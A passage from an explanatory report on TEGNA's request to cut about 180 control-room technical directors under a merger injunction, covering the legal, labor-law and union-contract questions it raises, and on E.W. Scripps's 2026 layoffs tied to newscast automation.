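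Nunley also has some flexibility. A preliminary injunction is temporary, and a judge who thinks one of its terms is causing needless harm will not usually keep that term just because someone objected to it before.

### Whether the cuts fit the order's purpose

The injunction is supposed to keep TEGNA independent and competitive. TEGNA can argue that an independent company chooses its own technology and staffing levels. If other station groups automate their control rooms and TEGNA cannot, the order will leave it with higher costs than its competitors, making it less competitive.

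Nexstar, TEGNA's owner, made a broader version of this argument in the appeal. In its July reply brief, Nexstar (2026) accused the plaintiffs of wrongly dismissing the injunction's harm to "Former-TEGNA." That name is now awkward for TEGNA, because its request is most persuasive if it comes from a company that still exists and runs its own business.

How TEGNA reached the decision will therefore matter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quoted a 2024 securities filing in which TEGNA described its board, before the merger, as "actively involved in overseeing, reviewing, and guiding the Company's corporate strategy," including investments and long-term plans. That board would presumably have discussed in full a system that changes how nearly every station puts its newscasts on air. TEGNA will have followed its pre-merger practice if Davis and Levy saw the costs,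 asked what happens when the software fails and considered keeping the technical directors. The board will look more like the one Nunley had just removed if they quickly approved a finished plan.

The plaintiffs are in a good position to find out. Besides the monthly minutes, Nunley has allowed them to demand evidence about compliance, and those demands don't count toward their limit for the trial. They could ask for the Cuez contract and the first budget that left out the technical directors.

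On the other side, the concern about a later sale applies regardless of who made the decision. Nunley wrote in August of "the potential for significant damage to TEGNA as an independent entity" if the companies failed to comply. He also agreed with the plaintiffs that the injunction's exceptions are narrow, and cited its warning against using them "as a pretext to undermine TEGNA's viability as a going concern." An exception that let TEGNA lay off nearly everyone in an occupation would be much broader than those he has allowed so far, which cover matters such as appointing officers and meeting obligations to lenders.

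TEGNA would find it much harder to hire nearly 180 technical directors at once than to replace one, especially if other stations had stopped training people for the job. It can say that technical directors are still easier to replace than a newsroom, because one from another city could learn a station's switcher in weeks, while a reporter who has covered a city hall for 15 years takes her sources with her when she leaves. But TEGNA would also need its old control-room equipment, which it may want to sell or stop maintaining once Cuez works.

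Both sides can cite Nexstar's earlier layoffs. Before the states sued, Nexstar laid off dozens of journalists at its three largest stations, in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, according to The Desk. A spokesperson called the layoffs "steps necessary to compete effectively in this period of unprecedented change." The plaintiffs can argue that Nexstar would make similar cuts at TEGNA. TEGNA can answer that the layoffs show large station groups cutting jobs without a merger, at stations they have owned for years.

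TEGNA had also laid off employees early in 2026, according to TheWrap. Those layoffs help TEGNA's case slightly, since they mean that reducing staff was ordinary for the company around the time of the sale. They are weaker evidence that eliminating a whole occupation was ordinary.

### What the appeal allows the judge to do

The Ninth Circuit is deciding how much of TEGNA the injunction may cover and whether the states may have one at all. Jacobson reported the hearing on November 17, and no decision was public by early December. Allowing TEGNA to use Cuez would leave both questions open, so Nunley could treat the request as a practical adjustment, like the changes for the shipyard.

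The plaintiffs could argue that dismissing nearly 180 people does not preserve the status quo. TEGNA could answer that its status quo in March 2026 included an automation program already under way, which the injunction stopped partway through. The plaintiffs' reading is more natural, because the technical directors are in their jobs today. If they lose those jobs while the appeal is pending, a later ruling would not easily restore the control rooms.

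If Nunley doubts his power to modify the injunction, the federal rules let him state that he would grant the request if the Ninth Circuit returned the matter to him, or that the request raises a substantial issue. The Ninth Circuit can then decide whether to send it back. He can also refuse the request or wait to rule on it.

Nunley's decision could have a smaller effect on the appeal. If he allows the cuts, the plaintiffs can argue that he adjusts his order when TEGNA needs it. If he refuses, Nexstar can cite the refusal to support its complaint that the injunction stops TEGNA from cutting costs, though the appeals judges will mostly rely on the evidence Nunley had in April.

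### Choices between yes and no

In the spring, DIRECTV asked Nunley to require more details from Nexstar and to allow staff reductions only if a TEGNA employee with personal knowledge swore to a declaration about them, according to Radio & Television Business Report. That request concerned the emergency order and layoffs by Nexstar, so DIRECTV can still oppose a larger plan more strongly. But because it did not demand a complete ban on layoffs then, it will have difficulty arguing that no reduction could ever be acceptable.

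A sworn declaration would help address the worry that Nexstar is behind the plan. TEGNA's chief executive or head of technology could testify to when the company chose Cuez, who approved the cuts and whether anyone at Nexstar took part. The declaration would not address the worry about a sale, because the emptied control rooms would be just as hard to restaff even if the testimony were true.

Nunley could deal with that by allowing the software but not the layoffs. TEGNA would finish installing Cuez, and the technical directors would operate it until the trial. The company would keep paying perhaps $5 million or $6 million in wages that it had planned to save. It could also compare on-air mistakes before and after each station changed over, evidence the case badly lacks. A buyer would then get the new system and people who know both ways of running a newscast. Of the possible compromises,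 this seems to fit the purpose of the injunction best, although TEGNA may see little point in it.

The judge could also let TEGNA leave jobs empty when people resign. If 15 percent of the technical directors left in a normal year, about 16 of the 180 would go by July. That would save TEGNA very little, but nobody would be dismissed. The announcement might raise that number, because people who expect to lose their jobs start looking for others. Stations could then run short of technical directors before Cuez was ready, even if the judge didn't allow TEGNA to cut anyone.

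Nunley could also allow the cuts only in the 20 markets where the merger did not give Nexstar a second big-network station. Nexstar has asked the appeals court to make the same distinction between markets, but Nunley refused in April to limit the injunction by market, so he is unlikely to do so for control rooms.

Nunley could attach conditions to any permission, such as requiring TEGNA to keep a working switcher in each control room, to offer the dismissed technical directors their jobs back if the court orders a sale, or to report each station's changeover to Stevens, the special master. The first two conditions would make the cuts easier to reverse, though people who have found other work may not want to return.

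### Responses and timetable

By early December, no response to the request by DIRECTV, the states or the unions was widely known, and neither was a hearing date or a ruling. The unions are not parties to the case, but they can give evidence to either side, as one union president did before the injunction.

Under the district's local rules, opponents normally have 14 days to answer a motion after it is filed, and the party that filed it has another 10 days to reply. The hearing must be at least 35 days after the filing. If TEGNA had filed on December 1, for example, the plaintiffs' answer would be due on December 15 and the hearing could take place on January 5 at the earliest.

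Nunley may rule without waiting for a hearing. On July 22, 2026, Plaintiff States and DIRECTV filed a motion about TEGNA's board and scheduled it for September 3. He decided it on August 6, four weeks before that date. That motion was more urgent than a request to save money, however, because it alleged a continuing violation of his order. TEGNA could still make many of the cuts before the trial if he rules by February, but a ruling in May would make the request nearly pointless.

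### Why federal layoff-notice law probably does not apply

TEGNA might have to give official notice before cutting nearly 180 jobs. The main US law on such notice is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff to the workers or their union, the state and the local government.

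TEGNA is easily big enough to be covered by the act, but the thresholds for job losses apply to each workplace separately. The act requires notice of a mass layoff, in which at least 50 full-time employees, and at least a third of the full-time staff, lose their jobs at a single site within 30 days. The one-third requirement doesn't apply if at least 500 people lose their jobs there. Closing a whole site, or a distinct unit within one, also requires notice, but only if at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs. A control room might count as such a unit, but it has fewer than 50 technical directors.

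Stations in different cities are separate sites under the act. The 180 cuts average about 2.8 for each of the 64 stations, or about 3.5 for each of the 51 markets. Even if TEGNA concentrated all the cuts in a few places, no more than three sites could lose 50 people. TEGNA can therefore almost certainly make the cuts without giving federal notice anywhere.

Spreading the cuts over time would not change this. The act can add together smaller layoffs at the same site over 90 days, which stops employers from avoiding notice by dismissing 30 people in March and another 30 in April. But if a station lost three technical directors in February and ten salespeople in April, the total would be only 13.

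State laws can be stricter, but probably not enough to matter here. California, where TEGNA has stations in Sacramento and San Diego, drops the one-third requirement for layoffs but keeps the threshold of 50 people. New York requires 90 days' notice and can apply when 25 people lose their jobs. Since 2025, its notice form has included a question about whether automation caused the layoffs, but TEGNA's station in Buffalo would have to file the form only if it cut at least 25 jobs, about nine times the company's average per station.

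TEGNA's technical directors may owe most of their warning to an antitrust case. Without the injunction, TEGNA could have told employees station by station, three at a time, without making the total number of cuts public. Because it needs a judge's permission, the approximate number became public before the company could carry out the plan. The warning is still a poor substitute for individual notice, because a technical director in Buffalo or Knoxville cannot tell from a national total when, or even whether, her job will end.

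Another federal law, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, may apply if TEGNA offers severance pay in return for a promise not to sue, as employers often do. In a group layoff, the act gives employees aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider such an offer and seven days to change their minds after signing. The company must also tell them the job titles and ages of the employees it selected and those it did not. These requirements delay the final agreement, but not necessarily the dismissals.

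### What union contracts may add

Where technical directors belong to a union, TEGNA may owe them more than these laws require. American labor law generally requires an employer to bargain with the union about the effects of a layoff, such as severance pay, transfers and the right to return if jobs reopen. Employers and unions more often dispute whether the employer must also bargain about the decision to automate, and a union may already have given up that right in its contract.

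A dispute at WKYC in Cleveland shows how much the wording can matter. The station fired photojournalist Matt Lawrence in March 2026 after he used his arm to "redirect," as TEGNA's lawyers put it, a coworker who was blocking his shot. His union, the National Association of Broadcast Employees and Technicians, part of the Communications Workers of America, sued in June to get his job back. The station has asked a federal judge in Ohio to dismiss the suit, according to The Desk's *WKYC Cleveland asks judge to dismiss lawsuit over photojournalist firing* (2026).

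The contract lets WKYC lay off or terminate employees "for lack of work or other legitimate business reasons." A separate provision lets it discipline them for cause. WKYC argues that it needs to satisfy only one of these provisions, so a legitimate business reason is enough to end someone's employment. The union says the dismissal violated the contract.

Lawrence's case is about alleged misconduct, but the layoff clause would help TEGNA in a dispute over Cuez. If software does the switching, the station could argue that it lacks work for a technical director, even if the union won Lawrence's case. The clause would apply only if the same contract covers the technical directors. It probably does, because the union has long represented broadcast technicians.

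Other terms in union contracts could still slow TEGNA down. They often require layoffs in order of seniority or promise severance pay based on years of service. Some broadcast contracts reserve certain technical equipment for union members. If a station under such a contract gave Cuez to a producer outside the union, the technicians could file a grievance, and an arbitrator might have to decide whether clicking through a rundown counts as operating a switcher. Contracts differ from station to station, and many stations have no union for their technical staff, so the rollout could be simple in some cities but take months of negotiation in others.

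Nunley's permission would remove the injunction as an obstacle, but TEGNA would still have to meet its obligations to each union under these contracts. The contracts could also help the plaintiffs, because a station that had agreed before March 2026 to bargain over new technology would have to keep doing so to follow its "pre-closing practices."

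## Scripps's October 2026 job cuts

E.W. Scripps, another large station group, did not need court approval to cut production jobs because no merger injunction applied to it. On October 27, 2026, it eliminated 431 positions and promised to create more than 100 new ones. Employees began receiving layoff notices and buyout offers that day, according to *Scripps begins new round of layoffs impacting technical, news production roles* (Keys, 2026).

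Scripps is close to TEGNA in size, with about 60 stations in 40 markets, according to the company press release *Scripps announces new regional leadership structure for Local Media* (McCarter, 2026). But TEGNA wants to install one system and cut one occupation, whereas Scripps cut many kinds of jobs while reorganizing its stations, paying down debt and changing its news format. Automation was part of these changes, but Scripps has not published the number of jobs that automation replaced.

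### The memo and the earlier cuts of 2026

Adam Symson, Scripps's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the cuts would help Scripps remain "a strong media company" by adapting to how people get their news. The new positions include local reporters and "community connection roles", and Symson hoped to fill as many as possible with laid-off employees, according to Seitz (2026), in *Scripps Layoffs Continue With 431 Cuts as CEO Promises 100 New Jobs*. Even if laid-off employees filled every new position, more than 300 people would still lose their jobs at Scripps.

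The memo also said that most of the restructuring was over, especially in the newsrooms. Symson still expected more cuts during the company's three-year transformation, but "not at the scale of those in 2026" (Butts, 2026, *Scripps Announces More Layoffs*).

Scripps cut 431 jobs in October, its largest round of the year. In early August it had announced 268 layoffs, most of them at its local stations. That brought the total since January to 432, and the company had also closed 126 vacant positions, according to TheWrap's *E.W. Scripps to Become an ‘AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company’ After Sweeping Layoffs*. In September Scripps cut 27 more jobs in station leadership and sales. The October cuts brought the total to about 890 filled positions in ten months.

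*Scripps says layoffs done for now, touts higher political ad forecast* (Keys, 2026) reports that the cuts came to nearly 20 percent of the workforce at the start of the year. That figure must include all of the year's cuts. In August the company put its cuts so far at 12 percent, which implies a starting workforce of roughly 4,650 if the vacancies count. The October cuts alone would then be about 9 percent.

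One of Keys's sources said that non-union workers in information technology and broadcast engineering received layoff notices. Two others said that unionized reporters, photographers and graphic designers were offered buyouts instead because of terms in their contracts. It is unclear whether any unionized technical directors were also offered buyouts.

### Denver and Colorado Springs

*Layoffs hit Colorado TV newsrooms owned by Scripps (again)* (Hutchins, 2026), an issue of Hutchins's newsletter about the state's news media, gives the fullest account of the cuts at particular stations. Roughly two dozen people lost their jobs at Denver's KMGH (Denver7). Bobby Bennett, a studio technician there, wrote on Facebook that the cuts had affected him and nearly 40 colleagues. Hutchins suggests that confusion that week may explain the higher number.

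The Denver cuts affected photographers, technicians, video editors and the assignment desk, which follows breaking news and sends crews to cover it. Rory Schmalzried, a station manager, wrote that 40 years in television had "abruptly" ended. Micah Smith, the evening anchor, kept her job. She said the newsroom was "hurting in a way I can't quite describe" and asked employers on LinkedIn about openings for her colleagues.

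Scripps spokesperson Molly Miossi said the lost jobs in Colorado were "primarily tied to traditional newscast production and station operations" and that the company had eliminated no anchor or reporter positions in Denver or Colorado Springs. She said most of the changes would happen behind the scenes, where "a new operating model and automation" would let journalists update stories all day. This is the company's clearest public link between the October cuts and automation, but Miossi did not separate the effects of automation from those of the new operating model.

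In Colorado Springs, Scripps owns KOAA and acquired a rival, KKTV, in a station swap. Both stations lost jobs in October, though no count is public. The Gazette, the local newspaper, had already reported 15 layoffs at Scripps's stations there in August. Some of those jobs may have been cut because the two stations now share work, not because of automation.

That summer, when Scripps came to own two stations in both Lexington, Kentucky, and Twin Falls, Idaho, Symson had told staff that the company could broaden its coverage there instead of "competing for the same finite resources and the same set of stories", according to RBR+TVBR's *Organizational Changes Tied To ‘Refounding Scripps’ Cut Jobs* (2026). The states suing Nexstar regard this kind of loss of competition between newsrooms as a harm.

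Scripps also cut management jobs for reasons unrelated to the control room. The September reorganization put Denver, Colorado Springs and Grand Junction under one regional general manager. Denver7's general manager left around that time, saying that Scripps had eliminated his position.

### Anchors and the new streams

Miossi's statement about on-air staff covered only Denver and Colorado Springs. Korach (2026) reported in *Anchors Away at Scripps* that three anchors at WMAR, Scripps's Baltimore station, posted a farewell video to viewers in August. WMAR replaced its live morning and evening news with a rolling stream of recorded stories, with graphics between them and no anchor. Scripps was adopting this format in about a dozen markets, mostly smaller ones. It told Korach that the format was not meant for every station and that anchors would stay in "many of our mid-to-large markets".

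Megan Pringle, a former WMAR reporter, wrote in a post that producers, photographers, editors and directors would lose their jobs along with the anchors. She argued that a company could not "replace people with a format and call it an investment in local news". Several current employees told Korach that Pringle had expressed what they were reluctant to say in public.

Critics also asked what such a station would do in an emergency. Scripps said its stations could interrupt the stream whenever the news warranted it, and Miossi gave viewers in Colorado a similar assurance in October. It is unclear how many control-room staff Scripps will keep at each station to do that, or what hours they will work.

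### Which system Scripps uses

Scripps was pushing more of its stations to use automated newscasts when it made the October cuts, according to Keys's sources. Nobody has publicly identified the software, and there is no public sign that it is Cuez.

Scrippscast is the only Scripps newscast system whose name is publicly known. WCPO, the company's Cincinnati station, began using this "computer-assembled format" for its 4 p.m. news in June 2023, according to local public radio station WVXU (2023). Reporters introduce themselves and their subjects in self-contained reports, which are separated by graphics such as "TOP STORIES". The anchor has a smaller role in this format, according to WVXU (2024).

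The company's current approach probably developed from Scrippscast. In his August memo, Symson traced the new way of producing news to technology and automated workflows from 2023, which let Scripps "allocate fewer resources to production tasks and more to reporting from the field." He also credited systems that Scripps employees had designed. The Baltimore stream, with its recorded stories and graphics, seems much like the Cincinnati newscast. Scripps may still use a different product to automate conventional newscasts with anchors, such as those in Denver.

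If Scrippscast or a successor is behind the cuts, Scripps is saving control-room labor differently from TEGNA. Cuez lets a producer put a fairly conventional newscast on air with fewer people, while Scripps has changed the newscast so that it needs less switching. Suppose a half-hour consists of ten recorded reports with a graphic before each. All 20 items are ready before it starts, nobody has to cut between an anchor and a reporter, and no live signal can fail, so a computer can play the items in order like a list of songs. A technical director would have almost nothing to do until the station broke in with live news, when it might need her badly.

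Some Scripps control rooms may have had few jobs left to automate. *Automation At WPCO-TV Cincinnati Means Lost Jobs*, an old, undated Adweek item, describes a plan to automate WCPO's studio and control room. Former employees estimated that 11 full-time and five part-time jobs were at risk. A station in nearby Dayton had cut its camera operators, floor director, audio engineer and graphics operator when it made a similar change.

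Scripps's journalists use a separate, internal AI platform called Engine Room, which the news director of its Cleveland station demonstrated for Eddings (2026). In February Symson said the company's new technology would relieve journalists of administrative tasks and not replace them, according to CNBC's *Scripps launches cost cutting, AI integration in latest effort*. He gave no such assurance about technicians. By August he was calling Scripps's local stations an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company", but the known features of Scrippscast do not require AI.

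### Falling revenue and debt

Scripps had financial reasons to cut jobs regardless of what software it owned. Dean Littleton, who runs its television business, said in an interview that core revenue at Scripps stations was 30 to 50 percent lower than 20 years earlier (Butts, 2026, *Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom*). Company-wide revenue was $490.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, down 9 percent from a year earlier.

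The day after the October cuts, Scripps raised its forecast for the year's political advertising to nearly $275 million, about 40 percent more than in 2022, the last midterm year. But most political advertising stops after an election, and Scripps had already committed much of the money to its lenders. It had $83 million in cash at the end of September and planned to repay at least $150 million of debt by the end of December.

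Scripps expects to have measures in place by the end of 2026 that save about $100 million a year. Its wider plan, which also includes revenue growth, is supposed to add $125 million to $150 million to annual earnings (before interest, taxes and some other costs) by 2028. Investors liked the company's direction, and its shares rose more than 20 percent on the day it reported weak second-quarter results, shortly after the August layoffs.

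Scripps says it is moving money from production to reporting, and the new jobs partly support that claim. But in October it created only about one position for every four it cut. Unless the new jobs pay far more than the old ones, most of the savings will not go to reporting.

### How many of the 431 jobs automation can explain

Scripps and its employees have not made enough information public to reliably count the jobs lost to newscast automation. Editor and Publisher's *Scripps eliminates 431 positions as it reshapes local news operations* (2026) lists technical and news production positions among those affected, but those categories include people whose work newscast automation cannot do. The day after the cuts, Lyn Plantinga, who heads Scripps's local stations, announced other changes in a memo published in FTVLive's *Here is the Scripps Spin on Putting People Out Of Work* (2026). They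 included regional copy-editing teams and a "leaner" structure for marketing and commercial production.

| Work affected | What is known | Could newscast automation explain the cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Studio and control room | At least one studio technician in Denver lost his job. | Yes, this is the likeliest case. |
| Video editing | Denver lost editors. | Perhaps in part, if reporters now edit their own stories with simpler tools. |
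| Photography and the assignment desk | Denver lost staff in both. | Hardly. Somebody still has to find and film the news. |
| Marketing and commercials | Stations share more people and technology. | No, though other software may have contributed. |
| Copy editing | Regional teams serve several stations. | No, the main change is centralization. |
| Information technology and engineering | Some non-union workers received layoff notices. | Unclear. Automated stations may need fewer engineers, or different ones. |

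Automation probably explains a good share of the job losses in studios and control rooms and few of the others, but no figure is available for how many jobs were lost there. Scripps gave a more useful breakdown in November 2024, when it laid off 118 people in Atlanta at Scripps News, its national news outlet. A letter to the state's workforce office listed 13 line producers, nine anchors and eight editors, but only four technical directors and four audio technicians, according to The Desk (2024). Those cuts show that a large layoff in television news can include very few technical directors, but they are a poor guide to the proportions at a local station in 2026 because Scripps News was replacing some of its schedule with documentaries and recorded programs.

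In its national employment figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups technical directors with many other kinds of producers and directors, including those in film and theater. A fall in that total would not show whether control rooms were losing people, let alone whether software was the reason.

Even a complete list of job titles would not establish what caused the cuts. Suppose a station has to save $200,000 a year and can dismiss either three reporters or three technicians. Without automation, it might dismiss the reporters, because it needs the technicians to put a newscast on air. If software can do the technicians' work, the station may dismiss them instead. Automation would then change which three people lose their jobs, but the need for savings would still be the reason for the cuts. Scripps's decision to cut production jobs in Denver while keeping its anchor and reporter positions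 fits that pattern, but the company might have protected the people viewers recognize even without automation.
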